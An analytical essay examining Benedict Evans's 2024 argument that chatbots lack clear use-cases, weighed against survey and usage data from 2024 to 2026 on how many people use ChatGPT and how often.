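# Benedict Evans's "Looking for AI use-cases" and the evidence on how often people use chatbots

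## What Evans argued in April 2024

In his April 2024 essay *Looking for AI use-cases*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans argued that chatbots such as ChatGPT had impressed many people who then found no use for them. Discussions of AI's popularity often conflate how many people use it, how often they use it, and why they do not use it more. Evans's essay deals almost entirely with the last question.

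Evans covered telecoms in investment banking and then the mobile industry as an independent analyst. He was a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz from 2014 to 2020 and has worked for himself since, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with Benedict Evans About AI and Software* (2026). His weekly newsletter had 175,000 subscribers by the end of 2023, he reports in *AI, and everything else* (2023), that year's edition of his slide presentation on the technology industry.

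ChatGPT had been public for about a year and a half when the essay appeared. It is a general-purpose chatbot that answers typed or spoken requests. It runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text to process and produce language. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are similar products. In the software business, a use-case is a specific task that a tool does well enough for the person who has that task to keep using it. A product has product-market fit if it meets a need so well that its intended customers adopt it and keep it.

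To see whether people keep using a product, companies count weekly active users, who use it at least once in a given week, and daily active users, who use it on a given day. Daily active users do not necessarily use the product every day. Suppose 700 people each open an app once a week, with 100 opening it each day. The app has 700 weekly active users and 100 daily active users, but nobody uses it daily. In his December 2023 slides, Evans put ChatGPT's weekly active users at 100 million, so the product already had a very large audience when he asked what it was for.

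### The lawyer and the spreadsheet

Evans starts with the home computers of around 1980, when people bought a machine and then wondered what to do with it. His father bought a ZX Spectrum in 1982, and Evans remembers playing a game on it and not much else.

Dan Bricklin watched a professor work through a spreadsheet in chalk on a blackboard, realised that software could do the same, and made VisiCalc, the first successful computer spreadsheet. To run it, a buyer needed an Apple II with extra memory, a disk drive, a monitor and a printer, which together listed at $2,875 in 1979, or about $12,000 in 2024 money. Accountants bought it at once, because it let them do a week's work in an afternoon. A lawyer or a graphic designer who saw the same demonstration might have been just as amazed but suggested showing it to the book-keeper. Lawyers needed a word processor, and designers needed programs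 such as PageMaker and Photoshop, which took longer to arrive.

Evans was in the lawyer's position with chatbots. Coding had taken off as a use in 2023, but he does not write code. Other people used chatbots to brainstorm, sort ideas or get a generic first draft. Students used them for homework, and designers used image generators to make rough concepts. Evans did none of these things, and after 18 months of experimenting he had found nothing that matched a task of his own.

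Evans admits that his own lack of a use-case proves very little, with a mock headline about a man who finds that new technology isn't for him. He cites "some of the survey data" to suggest that others share his experience, but he names no survey and gives no number. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ use of ChatGPT is ticking up* (2024), published the month before the essay, found that 23% of US adults had ever used ChatGPT, up from 18% the previous July, but this doesn't show how many used it more than once. A six-country survey that YouGov ran for the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism came too late to be his source, since Lebow's *Most adults aren’t using ChatGPT regularly* (2024) dates the report to May. Evans had evidently seen some data on repeat use, because the issue of Benedict's Newsletter (2024) that announced the essay also linked to data suggesting that ChatGPT "might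 have very poor retention", meaning that people tried it and did not return. His own usage charts followed that summer, in *The AI summer*. In April, his claim that many others shared his experience was a reasonable guess with little evidence behind it.

The comparison with VisiCalc also has a gap. VisiCalc could not draft a contract, so a lawyer who saw no use for it was right, and no amount of imagination would have helped until someone wrote a word processor. ChatGPT will draft a contract on request, so a lawyer who sees no use for it may be wrong about whether it fits the job, though whether the draft is any good is a separate question. Evans opens with a tool that could not do the work, then spends most of the essay on people who do not see what a tool could do for them. He was still using the example of the lawyer and the spreadsheet when he spoke to Stratechery in February 2026.

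### The universal tool and two objections to it

Evans questioned a hope, shared by many people in technology, that one LLM could do any task without anyone writing software for it. Because of that hope, it matters that some people have no need of a chatbot, which would hardly matter if a chatbot were just one more program. A spreadsheet cannot do word processing, and a PC can do both only after someone has written each application. With the hoped-for LLM, a user who wanted to dispute a parking ticket or file a tax return would just ask. The model would work out what data was needed, find the right websites, prompt the user for the right information, read a photo of a mortgage statement and fill in the forms.

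Evans thinks this hope explains why Bill Gates ranked ChatGPT with the graphical user interface (GUI), the windows, menus and buttons that replaced typed commands. With a GUI, users no longer have to memorise commands, but somebody still has to make every button. That work would also become unnecessary if the LLM thesis is right.

His weaker objection is that the models were not good enough yet. An LLM produces what an answer would probably look like, which is enough for some tasks but misleading for others. Evans's 2023 slides include a reference to an economics paper that does not exist. The reference is convincing because it combines likely parts. Economic history papers attract many citations, Douglass North is one of the most cited authors, his most-cited joint paper appeared in *The Journal of Economic History*, and economics papers usually have two authors.

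How much this matters depends on the task. In an earlier essay, *Unbundling AI* (2023), Evans described asking ChatGPT for his own biography. It gave him the right kind of university and the right kind of jobs, which is useless to someone who wants to know where he studied. It might be perfect for a novelist inventing a character. It would also be useful to Evans if someone asked him for a long biography, because he could correct a draft faster than he could write one. The objection weakens as models improve, and Evans grants that error rates were falling, though he says nobody knew how far they would fall.

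The deeper objection is that someone has to think of the use-case, however good the technology gets. They have to notice that an activity takes up a lot of time and realise that this tool could do it instead.

Part of the difficulty is habit. In Google's early years, people were used to building careful logical queries for specialised databases, and bookshops sold guides to searching the web. They took a while to learn that they could type roughly what they wanted. People usually start by using a new tool for the work they already do, and only later rearrange the work around it. If habit were the only difficulty, it would go away with time.

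But Evans also holds that finding the use is not the user's job. Bricklin had to realise that software could do spreadsheets, design and write the program, and then tell accountants why they should want it. Generative AI might shrink the programming to almost nothing, but someone would still have to notice the use and sell it. Everybody knows that they do their taxes, but most of what software automates is work that people don't experience as a separate task until a salesman describes it. Talking to Stratechery two years later, Evans imagined a salesman asking customers whether they realised they were spending a day a week on something that could be a button.

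The deeper objection would hold even if the weaker one were answered. A flawless VisiCalc would still not have interested the lawyer, and a chatbot that never made a mistake would still produce nothing until somebody typed a request. But the objection assumes that users have to think of those requests themselves. If software could monitor a person's week and propose what to automate, better technology would address the deeper problem too.

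Evans's argument about selling looks weaker. He says makers of office software often wrongly assume that users will see a new tool and want it without a sales force. He thinks only a very small percentage of the target users will explore one unprompted. He allows for a tiny number of exceptions, and ChatGPT is arguably one of them. Pew found that 20% of employed Americans had used it for work by February 2024, up from 8% in March 2023. The share was a third among workers with a postgraduate degree and 8% among those with a high school diploma or less. Many people therefore explored it, though having used a chatbot for work at some point is well short of having a use-case. The gap by education fits Evans's view that chatbots suit some kinds of work much better than others.

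Big Medium's *Looking for AI use cases*, a response from a design firm, accepts the deeper objection and argues that designers and product makers must find the nerve to drop old assumptions and notice new uses. It points out that people who first saw a computer inside a watch expected to use it as a computer or as a watch, and were slow to picture anything new. It says little about selling, which Evans thinks almost every new product needs, even a good one.

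### Counting elevator operators

Evans did have one task that he thought a chatbot should manage, which was finding the number of elevator operators in the United States over time for a chart about automation. The chatbot could not do it, and the essay shows his attempts in three screenshots. Their file names are dated 17 April 2024 in *Looking for AI use cases*, a copy of the essay on the site of Mosaic Ventures, a venture capital firm.

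He then imagines giving the same one-line request to a human intern, who might also struggle. The intern would have to guess several details missing from the request. Evans wanted a series, probably with one number a year but perhaps one a decade. It should count elevator operators but not other employees of companies that operate elevators, and cover the whole country rather than single states.

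Next the intern would go to the US Census website. The Census collects this kind of data, but at several levels of detail, at different intervals and with definitions that change every few decades. At some point it stopped counting elevator operators, so only the old data include them. The site has dozens of separate tools, and finding anything there takes expertise. Evans, who knows these sources, would tell the intern to try FRED, a large online database of economic statistics. If FRED didn't have the data, the quickest way would be to search scans of the old *Statistical Abstracts*, official yearbooks of US figures, on Google Books, where they are easier to search, and type in the numbers one year at a time. In the end Evans typed in the data himself.

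This example is an odd choice to support the deeper objection, because Evans had no trouble noticing the task. He knew exactly what he wanted and asked for it. The chatbot failed to infer what he had left unsaid and to navigate a difficult archive. A better model could guess from general knowledge that he meant national figures by occupation, and could learn to use the Census website as he once did. The example therefore belongs with the weaker objection, and it is the part of the essay that better models are most likely to make outdated.

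Evans draws another point from it, which holds up better. All that knowledge has to be somewhere, and he asks whether it should be in a better model or in an app whose designer understands data retrieval, taxes or parking tickets. A GUI shows users what they can do, but it also gives the computer what its designers already know about the problem. A form with a box for "occupation" and a switch between "state" and "national" settles two of the intern's questions in advance. With an open prompt, the user has to supply all of that every time or hope that the model learned it in training.

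Evans had approached this problem differently in 2023 in *Unbundling AI*, where he compared ChatGPT's empty text box to an empty spreadsheet with even fewer constraints. Excel now opens with templates so that nobody has to face the blank grid. ChatGPT users were collecting tricks for phrasing their requests, and Evans thought this took them back to the typed commands that GUIs had replaced. He argued that a technology that needs a manual isn't really working in natural language. He then saw the problem as mostly one of interface, but by April 2024 he was focusing on an earlier step, whether anyone has thought of the task in the first place.

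### SQL or HAL 9000

Evans ends by suggesting that LLMs may turn out to be "the new SQL, not the new HAL9000". HAL 9000, the talking computer that runs the spaceship in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, stands for one machine that does everything. SQL is the language that programs use to get information out of databases. An enormous amount of software relies on it, though hardly anyone outside software thinks about it. Evans had already compared an earlier kind of AI to SQL in 2018. In a passage that pbokelly (2018) quotes, he recalled that databases once helped Walmart manage its stock better than its rivals, but that SQL "became part of everything and then disappeared", so a retailer would no longer impress anyone by boasting that it used databases.

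Evans expected LLMs to follow the same pattern as office software. A typical big company pays for hundreds of separate online applications, although in principle it could run most of its paperwork in Excel, email and a database. Each application takes one job out of those general tools and gives it its own screens and steps. Buyers find that easier to grasp than being told they could do it all in Excel, and a sensible manager wouldn't ask the accounts clerk to improvise an invoicing system in a spreadsheet or in ChatGPT. Evans saw the same thing starting with LLMs. OpenAI and Anthropic were saying that general-purpose agents, systems that carry out a task of many steps by themselves, were very close, while many startups were paying them for access to their models to build apps that each did one thing. This shows where founders thought the money was in 2024, but not whether a later model would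 make their apps unnecessary.

Evans expects LLMs to make it possible to automate orders of magnitude more work, including tasks that no software could do before or that would have cost too much to program. He doubts only that this will happen all at once. He argues that people will still have to find the uses and build for them one at a time, as they did with the previous generation of machine learning. That technology could pick out the angry customers in a call centre's recordings, and more than a decade after its breakthrough people were still founding companies to solve newly noticed problems of the same type.

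He puts even this conditionally, and much of the end of the essay consists of questions. He asks whether a model could generate a suitable GUI for each task as it comes up, guiding users as a dedicated app does without anyone having to build one. He also asks whether several agents working together could have found the elevator operators. He does not try to answer either question.

The largest exception to his argument is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with something like the full range of human mental abilities. Evans likes to describe AI as a supply of interns, who are useful once somebody has worked out what to give them. If the technology became far more than that, he writes, "then it wouldn't be a tool anymore", and the argument about use-cases would no longer apply. He does not say how capable a system would have to be, or how anyone would know it had reached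 that point. This makes the deeper objection hard to refute, because if a system one day begins to find its own tasks, a defender of Evans can always answer that it is no longer the kind of thing he was writing about.

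## The figures Evans used to show that few people use chatbots daily

Evans offered almost no numbers in April 2024. By July he had a chart, and he wrote more bluntly in *The AI summer* (2024) that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months, but "most of them haven't been back". He has put a similar chart in every presentation since, with newer surveys each time and, in 2026, figures that originated with OpenAI.

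### The six-country survey

The July chart used data from Fletcher and Nielsen's *What Does the Public in Six Countries Think of Generative AI* (2024), the Reuters Institute report. YouGov surveyed 12,217 people online between 28 March and 30 April 2024, about 2,000 in each country. Respondents ticked the AI tools they had heard of, then said how often they "typically" used each one: daily, weekly, monthly, once or twice, or never. Digital Trends' *Few people are using ChatGPT and other AI tools regularly, study suggests* wrongly gave the number of respondents as 6,000.

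| Country | Had heard of ChatGPT | Had ever used it | Had used it only once or twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 61% | 35% | 15% |
| United States | 53% | 32% | 10% |
| United Kingdom | 58% | 29% | 15% |
| Argentina | 41% | 28% | 11% |
| France | 55% | 27% | 13% |
| Japan | 56% | 22% | 12% |

Daily use of ChatGPT was 7% in the US, 2% in the UK and France, and 1% in Japan.

These numbers support Evans less well than his sentence suggests. People who had used ChatGPT only once or twice were a narrow majority of its users in the UK and Japan, but under a third in the US. They averaged about 44% across the six countries. Evans also made a looser claim, that most people had either played with it once or twice or went back only every couple of weeks. That fits the UK, where about two-thirds of users turned to it less than weekly, but not the US, where 7% of respondents used it daily and another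 11% weekly. Those two groups were more than half of the 32% of Americans surveyed who had ever tried it. The programmer Simon Willison objected at the time to reading the survey as proof that few people use these tools. He thought the American figures were higher than he would have expected (Willison, 2024, *30th May 2024*).

Evans also said that most people who tried ChatGPT "didn't see how it was useful". YouGov's frequency question can't establish that, because it didn't cover why people stayed away. Other answers in the survey help a little. The web version of the Reuters Institute's *What does the public in six countries think of generative AI* reports that 11% of respondents had made text, images or other media with AI just to play around or experiment, and 9% had looked for information for the same reason. Yet most people who had used AI to make something thought it did the job well,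 and most who had used it for information trusted the answers at least somewhat. So a fair number of people apparently tried the tool, were content with the result and seldom returned. Evans's lawyer does roughly the same after seeing the spreadsheet, and this pattern supports Evans's argument better than the daily figures do.

In the six countries combined, 56% of people aged 18 to 24 had used ChatGPT, compared with 16% of those aged 55 and over. But just over half of those young users used it monthly or less.

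The survey's method could both overstate and understate use. An online panel misses people who are offline and over-represents the well educated, so use across the whole population was probably lower. But the survey asked about each brand separately, so someone who used Microsoft's Copilot every day and ChatGPT once a month did not count as a daily ChatGPT user. Fletcher and Nielsen also warn that respondents would mostly overlook AI built into other products.

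Evans raised some doubts himself, noting that someone who has paid $650 for a smartphone has already decided that it's useful, whereas a website costs nothing to abandon, and that the best models were often behind a paywall. He also thought that the number of active users had barely grown in the previous 9 to 12 months. If so, growth soon picked up. Weekly use of chatbots and similar tools in the same six countries rose from 18% to 34% by the next round, Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025).

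### Pilots in companies

Evans saw the same pattern in business. The consultancy Bain surveyed companies about LLMs in October 2023 and February 2024, and separated pilots from "production", meaning use in a company's actual work. Evans preferred this to surveys that ask whether anyone in the organisation uses AI. He read Bain's data as showing that everyone was running tests but far fewer companies trusted an LLM with part of their business. Adoption was furthest along in coding and marketing, and much lower among lawyers and HR departments. The consultancy Accenture said in the summer of 2023 that it had done $300 million of generative AI work for clients across 300 projects. Because the projects averaged $1 million each, Evans took them to be pilots.

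Company pilots are only loosely comparable to consumer use, because a company with a pilot hasn't decided yet, while someone who tries ChatGPT twice and leaves has made a decision, at least for now. Evans points out that big companies typically take longer to buy software than the time since the launch of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. A technology on its way to success would also have produced many pilots by February 2024. However, "production" is a generous category, because it includes any company that uses an LLM for anything.

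Bain's later rounds are more informative because companies had had time to choose by then. Evans was still charting them in May 2026, with data up to the third quarter of 2025, under the same heading, "Everyone has a pilot".

### Weekly users who are not daily users

By May 2025, many of the people in Evans's charts had returned to using chatbots. Evans's *GenAI's adoption puzzle* (May 2025) reports that about 30% of people use a chatbot every week and between 5% and 15% use one every day. The May 2025 edition of his slides, *AI eats the world*, names as sources six American surveys from late 2024, by Pew, a technology trade association, two groups of economists, Bain and KPMG. Evans asks why, if chatbots are a life-changing technology, so many people who know how to use one find it useful only once a week.

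This is a different complaint from the one Evans made in 2024, when his example was a lawyer who had no use for a spreadsheet. Low daily use shows that chatbots haven't become a habit like messaging or social media, but someone who opens ChatGPT every Sunday to plan the week's meals still has a use-case.

The spread from 5% to 15% is also wide, and much of it may come from differences in the questions. By November 2025 Evans had ten surveys on one chart. In that month's edition of *AI eats the world*, he called them "early, scattered and inconsistent", but added that an engagement gap seemed clear. Some gap between weekly and daily use is bound to appear, because everyone who uses a chatbot daily also uses it weekly. The size of the gap is what matters, and the surveys were inconsistent on that.

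The same slides include a better series from Deloitte, which surveyed people in the US and the UK every June from 2023 to 2025. Evans headed it "Still more experimentation than daily use". This heading doesn't account for people who have settled into using a chatbot once or twice a week, and it seems odd to call them experimenters in the product's third year.

Evans ended the 2025 essay by telling readers who used five LLMs a day, and whose friends did the same, that they were in a bubble. His own circle could have misled him too. In a poll that September, 79% of his newsletter's readers said they used AI daily, according to Robeco, an asset manager.

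### What the daily/weekly ratio measures

Evans called the gap a bad "DAU/WAU ratio", meaning daily active users divided by weekly active users. Companies calculate this ratio from their logs, and his surveys do not measure it. The ratio equals the average number of days a week that a weekly user is active, divided by seven.

Suppose a product has 30 weekly users. If ten of them use it every day and the other twenty use it once a week, about 13 people use it on an average day, and DAU/WAU is 43%. If all 30 instead use it on exactly three days a week, the daily average and the ratio are the same. A survey would find that a third of the users were daily users in the first case and that none were in the second.

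Dividing Evans's 5% to 15% by his 30% gives a ratio of 17% to 50%. If the people who answered "daily" meant every day, the true DAU/WAU must be at least about 29% at the low end and 57% at the high end, because the other weekly users are also each active on at least one day in seven. If some of the people who answered "daily" meant only working days, the true figures could be a little lower.

This matters less for Evans's own question, which is whether people have made chatbots a habit. Asking them is a more direct way to find out than computing DAU/WAU, which can't distinguish the two groups of 30. The error matters when he brings in social media. He argues that the industry learned to dismiss weekly and monthly figures for apps such as WhatsApp and Instagram and to look at DAU instead. But a survey's daily figure leaves out everyone who uses a chatbot on, say, four days a week, while a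 social network would count each of those people in its DAU on four days out of seven. Comparing the two figures therefore makes chatbot use look lower than it is relative to social media use.

Evans also asks why Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, always announces weekly users. He writes that Altman knows daily active users are the standard measure and was trying to build a social media app at the time. It's reasonable to suspect that OpenAI's daily number is less flattering, but Altman's choice doesn't show how much lower it is. Weekly users outnumber daily users for any product that some people skip on some days, so a company that wants a big number will prefer the weekly one whether its daily users are 30% or 70% of its weekly users.

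### Why other measures tell even less

Although Evans complains about weekly user figures, he thinks they at least count something specific. His *AI metrics* (June 2025) describes some worse measures. Surveys still asked people whether they had used AI in the last year. Some respondents would think of ChatGPT and others of Snapchat filters or Alexa, and a single visit to ChatGPT would count as a yes. A big company that says it uses AI may be rebuilding its invoicing around an LLM, or it may just have someone in marketing who sometimes makes mock-ups with an image generator.

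Google and Microsoft had published charts of the tokens their systems generated. Tokens are the fragments of words that an LLM reads and writes. Evans compares these charts to reports of internet traffic in 1996, which showed that something was growing but not what. The total rises if more people use AI, but also if the same people make longer requests or switch to agents, which use far more tokens for each request. Google was also showing AI summaries to people who had only run an ordinary search. Most of the tokens came from businesses whose software called the models directly, so the total was a poor measure of how many people had taken up chatbots.

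He doubts that counting users will make sense for long. If LLMs end up mostly inside other products, asking how often someone uses one will be like asking how many times a day they use a database. The same doubt applies to his own charts, because they leave out anyone who uses LLMs only through single-purpose apps, where he expects most of the value to be.

### A thousand messages a year

Until 2026 Evans had relied on polls. In February he turned to figures from OpenAI's year-end recap, which showed each user their total messages, number of chats and busiest day (MacRumors, *ChatGPT Now Has a 2025 Year-End Summary Feature Like Spotify Wrapped*, 2025). Evans's *How will OpenAI compete?* (2026) reported that 80% of users had sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, which he calculated as fewer than three prompts a day. In the next paragraph he described the same 80% as using ChatGPT "a couple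 of times a week at most".

The second description doesn't follow from the first. A thousand messages a year is 2.7 a day. Someone who sent three messages in one sitting a day would reach 1,000 in 333 days, while someone with two sittings a week would need to send almost ten each time. Both patterns are plausible, and there is no way to distinguish them from a yearly total. The recap also gave each user's number of chats, which Evans doesn't use but which would have been a better guide to how often they came back.

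Evans's claim that most users lacked a daily habit is better supported. People in the 80% sent at most a thousand messages each, and many must have sent far fewer. Anyone who sent fewer than 365 cannot have used ChatGPT every day of the year. Evans doesn't say how many people that was, but the group was probably not small.

The message counts are harder to interpret for new users. Someone who signed up on 1 October and sent ten messages a day would have sent only about 820 by the time the recap appeared in late December. Evans acknowledges that use probably grew during the year.

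Total traffic offers a rough check. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* summarises a study by researchers at OpenAI, Harvard and Duke, who counted about 2.5 billion messages a day from more than 700 million weekly users in mid-2025. That is roughly 3.6 messages a day per weekly user, or 1,300 a year, even though four-fifths of users sent fewer than 1,000. A minority sending many thousands could explain the difference, which would fit Evans's picture of a product that a few people use intensively and most use lightly.

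### What "user-reported" means

Evans charted the recap figures in the May 2026 edition of *AI eats the world* and labelled them "user-reported". The chart gives the highest and lowest totals observed among users in the top 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%. The recap showed users how they ranked. A writer at Android Authority, for example, was in the top 1% for messages sent. Presumably someone collected the totals and ranks that users shared and looked for the lowest total in each band.

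Heavy users are more likely to volunteer their numbers, which would make an ordinary poll unreliable. That matters less here because OpenAI calculated the ranks. One genuine report of 950 messages and a place in the top 20% is enough to show that about 80% of the ranked users sent fewer. However, the cut-off depends on the lowest report in the band, so a single faked or misread screenshot could move it.

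A bigger uncertainty is which group of users the 80% was calculated from. OpenAI offered the recap in only six countries, and in India only to paying customers, according to OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT*. Users also had to have memory and chat history turned on and to have reached a minimum level of activity. If OpenAI ranked people only against others who qualified, it had already removed the lightest users, and the share of all users below 1,000 messages would be higher than 80%. If it ranked them against everyone who had sent a message in 2025, the 80% would include people who tried ChatGPT once and never returned. Evans cites the figure alongside OpenAI's 800 to 900 million weekly users, who would be more regular users than everyone who had sent a message that year. The recap also excluded accounts provided by employers and universities, so it missed some of the people most likely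 to use ChatGPT all day.

In the May slides, Evans no longer says "a couple of times a week" and concludes only that ChatGPT "isn't a daily essential" for at least 80% of users. The figures come closer to supporting this claim.

### The survey charts of 2026

In February Evans added that even American teenagers were much more likely to use ChatGPT a few times a week or less than to use it several times a day. The comparison leaves out teenagers who use it about once a day, so it doesn't show whether daily use is common among teenagers.

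His May slides handle this more fairly, showing daily and weekly use side by side for three groups of Americans: adults surveyed by a group of economists in November 2025, 13- to 17-year-olds surveyed by Pew in October 2025, and 14- to 29-year-olds surveyed by Gallup in March 2026. Weekly use is again higher than daily use. Young people are the keenest users, so a gap among them would be hard to attribute to older people's slowness with new technology. But the chart can't show whether the gap was closing, because different organisations surveyed different age groups on different dates.

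A second chart uses Gallup's surveys of American workers in seven industries from June 2023 to December 2025. Evans acknowledges that use at work had grown rapidly, but asks how people get from "I used it last week" to relying on it daily. Frequency is a poor guide to importance, because much office work isn't done every day. An accountant who closes the books once a month may depend completely on software they don't use for the other three weeks.

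## The case that adoption has been fast, and what repeated surveys show

People who think AI has spread remarkably fast usually point to how many people adopted it and how soon. *After the ChatGPT Moment*, published by the research group Epoch AI in July 2025, estimates that 10% of the US population used ChatGPT weekly just under two years after its release in November 2022, and 30% about six months after that. Evans had also put weekly chatbot use at about 30% in May 2025. But Epoch AI compared its figure with earlier technologies at the same age, while Evans compared his with messaging and social media apps that people open every day.

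### Ahead of the historical trend

Epoch AI began with a graph by Nicholas Felton and Karl Hartig, which shows the share of US households with electricity, telephones, microwaves and other technologies in each year. For each technology, it measured how long the share took to reach 10%, 30%, 50% and 70%. It then fitted a line for each level to see how the time had changed over the twentieth century. The time to reach 70% of households fell from about 40 years in 1900 to about 17 in 2000.

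If ChatGPT had followed the other technologies' trend lines, extended to 2022, it would have taken about 8 years to reach 10%, 10.5 years to reach 30% and 13 years to reach 70%. It had reached the first two levels, each in about a quarter of the expected time.

The trend is less certain than the lines make it look, because it relies on a small number of technologies. At the 10% level, adoption didn't really speed up, and the line slopes slightly toward slower adoption. Epoch AI also kept only technologies that had reached 70% in data ending in 2005. That excludes products that stalled, which makes past adoption look faster than it was, but it also excludes the internet, which probably makes it look slower. The graph counts households, so one telephone counted for a whole family, whereas Epoch AI counted ChatGPT's users individually. These problems seem unlikely to explain the difference between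 eight years and two.

The American user numbers are estimates too. Epoch AI multiplied the number of ChatGPT users worldwide by the US share of visits to ChatGPT's website. For daily use in March 2025, it multiplied 160 million daily users by 15.7% and divided by a US population of 340 million, which gives 7.4%. This method works only if American users visit about as often as users elsewhere.

In June 2025, 22% of the Americans in the Reuters Institute survey used ChatGPT at least weekly and 10% used it daily. The daily figure fits Epoch AI's estimate reasonably well, but Epoch AI's 30% for weekly use looks high. Applying the 15.7% U.S. share to the 500 million users that Epoch AI lists for April 2025 gives only 23% of Americans. Adoption still looks fast after this correction, since 22% after two and a half years is far ahead of a trend in which the first 10% takes eight years.

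Epoch AI's inputs also give a rough version of the ratio of daily to weekly users (DAU/WAU) that Evans wanted from OpenAI. ChatGPT had 160 million daily users in March and about 500 million weekly users in April, a ratio of about 32%, so the average weekly user opened it on a little over two days a week. Evans was right to suspect that the daily number was much less impressive. But Epoch AI thought it plausible that 10% of Americans were using some chatbot daily by the summer of 2025, so adoption was ahead of the trend even on the stricter measure.

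### Comparing a free website with electricity

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who survey Americans about generative AI, found that it had spread faster than computers or the internet. The Reuters Institute calculated in 2025 that weekly AI use in the six countries it surveyed had grown about three times as fast as internet use did around 2000, when growth by a similar proportion took about three years. But the institute treated its two surveys as a year apart when the gap was about 14 months, so two and a half times would be closer.

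Evans thinks such comparisons are unfair but still informative. To get the internet in 1997, a family had to buy a computer and pay for a connection, and to get electricity, a household had to wait for someone to run a wire to it. ChatGPT is a free website that works on devices people already own, so its fast early adoption partly reflects how many people already had a phone and a browser.

The objection seems right about first use. Epoch AI's trend partly allows for it, because better infrastructure is probably one reason later technologies spread faster, but households still had to buy or install everything on the graph. Other online services are a fairer comparison, and ChatGPT still does well against them. Epoch AI found only two products, Pokémon Go and Threads, that could plausibly have reached 100 million users faster. But fast initial adoption doesn't answer Evans's complaint that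 most of the 100 million hadn't been back.

The objection is much weaker for repeated use, because a site being free can't explain why someone still uses it every week two years later.

Counting only paying users also avoids the objection, because people who pay for AI have made the same kind of decision as smartphone buyers. *How people use AI in 2026* (Alexander, 2026) reports that 10% of respondents to the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey paid for AI with their own money and 9% had paid access through work or school. That is a substantial group, but much smaller than the half of the public who used AI weekly. Epoch AI's figures imply that the paying share of ChatGPT's users fell from about 5.5% in January 2024 to 4% in April 2025, as the number of free users grew faster than the number of paying ones.

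OpenAI's revenue nevertheless grew very quickly. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) put it at an annualised $13 billion in August 2025 and $19 billion by mid-December. Some customers clearly found the product worth paying for, but total revenue doesn't show how many people paid or how often they used it.

### Three rounds of the same survey

The best evidence on whether people are using AI more often comes from the survey that Evans charted in 2024, because the Reuters Institute has repeated it twice. Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher (2026) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of nine countries between 14 August and 28 September 2026 for the latest round, *Generative AI and News Report 2026*. Australia, Finland and Norway were new, so the averages below cover only the original six countries.

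| Average of six countries | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had ever used generative AI | 40% | 61% | – |
| Used it at least weekly | 18% | 34% | 51% |
| Used it daily | 7% | 16% | 28% |
| Daily users as a share of weekly users | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| Used ChatGPT at least weekly | 11% | 22% | 34% |

Daily use quadrupled while weekly use almost tripled. If "daily" means every day, the lowest possible DAU/WAU ratio for AI tools as a whole rose from about 48% to 61%. By 2026 the share of people using AI daily was almost as large as the weekly share that Evans found unimpressive in May 2025. His 2024 chart would have been badly wrong as a forecast.

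The group Evans was describing also grew, though. The share of respondents who used AI weekly but not daily rose from 11% to 23%. They became a smaller share of a much larger group of users, and about half the public still didn't use these tools weekly.

The daily figure combines every tool in the survey, including Meta AI, which people can use inside WhatsApp and Instagram. In Argentina, 13% of respondents used Meta AI daily in 2025, compared with 16% who used ChatGPT daily. Some of the increase may therefore come from people who asked a question while already in a messaging app, which is a weaker sign of habit than opening a chatbot on purpose.

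Looking at ChatGPT alone avoids this problem. Between 2024 and 2025, its daily use rose from 7% to 10% in the US, from 2% to 6% in France, from 1% to 6% in Japan, and from 2% to about 5% in the UK.

Between those two rounds, the share of ChatGPT users across the six countries who had used it only once or twice fell from about 44% in 2024 to about 35% in 2025. This drop understates the improvement in retention, because the 2025 figure includes many new users who had had little time to form a habit. The US was the exception, with the share rising from 31% to 33%.

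Weekly use of any AI tool also grew more slowly in the US, where it rose from 31% to 36% between 2024 and 2025, than in Denmark, where it rose from 15% to 34%, or Argentina, where it rose from 21% to 51%. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that weekly use in the US had reached 49% by the next survey round, although in the autumn of 2025 an American could reasonably have concluded that the technology was levelling off.

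The survey has the usual weaknesses of an online panel, and people may misremember what they did or say what they think sounds good. These problems affect the estimated level of use more than the trend, since the method stayed much the same. The list of tools went from 14 in 2024 to 13 in 2025, but the tools added or dropped had few users. The Reuters Institute advises readers to ignore differences of two percentage points or less, and the changes in weekly and daily use are far larger than that.

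### What the additional users were doing

The 2024 and 2025 surveys suggest that the increase in use was more than the experimentation Evans described in his slides. The share of respondents who had used AI in the past week to look for information just to play around or experiment barely changed, going from 5% to 6%. Over the same period, the share who had asked for advice rose from 6% to 11%, and the share who had asked factual questions rose by the same amount. By 2026, 20% had asked for advice, 18% had asked factual questions, and 24% had researched a topic.

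Most of this is close to what people already did with a search engine. When asked why they used AI, 64% of respondents in 2026 chose faster and easier answers, and only 21% said it gave them more reliable information than other sources. Epoch AI's polling in late 2025 found a similar pattern in the US, where 58% of people who had used AI in the past week had used it to look something up. Writing help was the next most common use, at 32%.

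This partly answers Evans's deeper objection that somebody has to notice a use-case before anyone can benefit. People already know that they look things up, so chatbots could spread widely by making familiar tasks like this more convenient, without users first having to notice tasks they had overlooked. Evans might fairly reply that people usually start with the work they already do, and that the survey shows them still at that stage. But a faster way to look things up is a use-case by any ordinary definition, and millions of people have kept using it.

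### American polls

Other polls mostly show that use has grown, but their estimates of how many people use AI differ widely. Epoch AI's December 2025 article cites two examples. In one poll of American voters, about 57% had used at least one AI service in the past week. In another, from November, only 38.9% said they used AI tools once or twice a week or more. Some people may have used AI that week without considering themselves weekly users, and a list of named products may have reminded others of use they had forgotten. Changing the question can apparently shift the result as much as a year of growth, so it is safer to compare results within a single survey series.

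The second of those polls showed almost no growth from June's 36.5%, which fits the slow American growth in the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*, however, reports polling by Epoch AI and Ipsos in which the share of adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. That is a very steep rise for five months, and an unusually low March reading would exaggerate it, but the direction agrees with the 2026 Reuters Institute survey.

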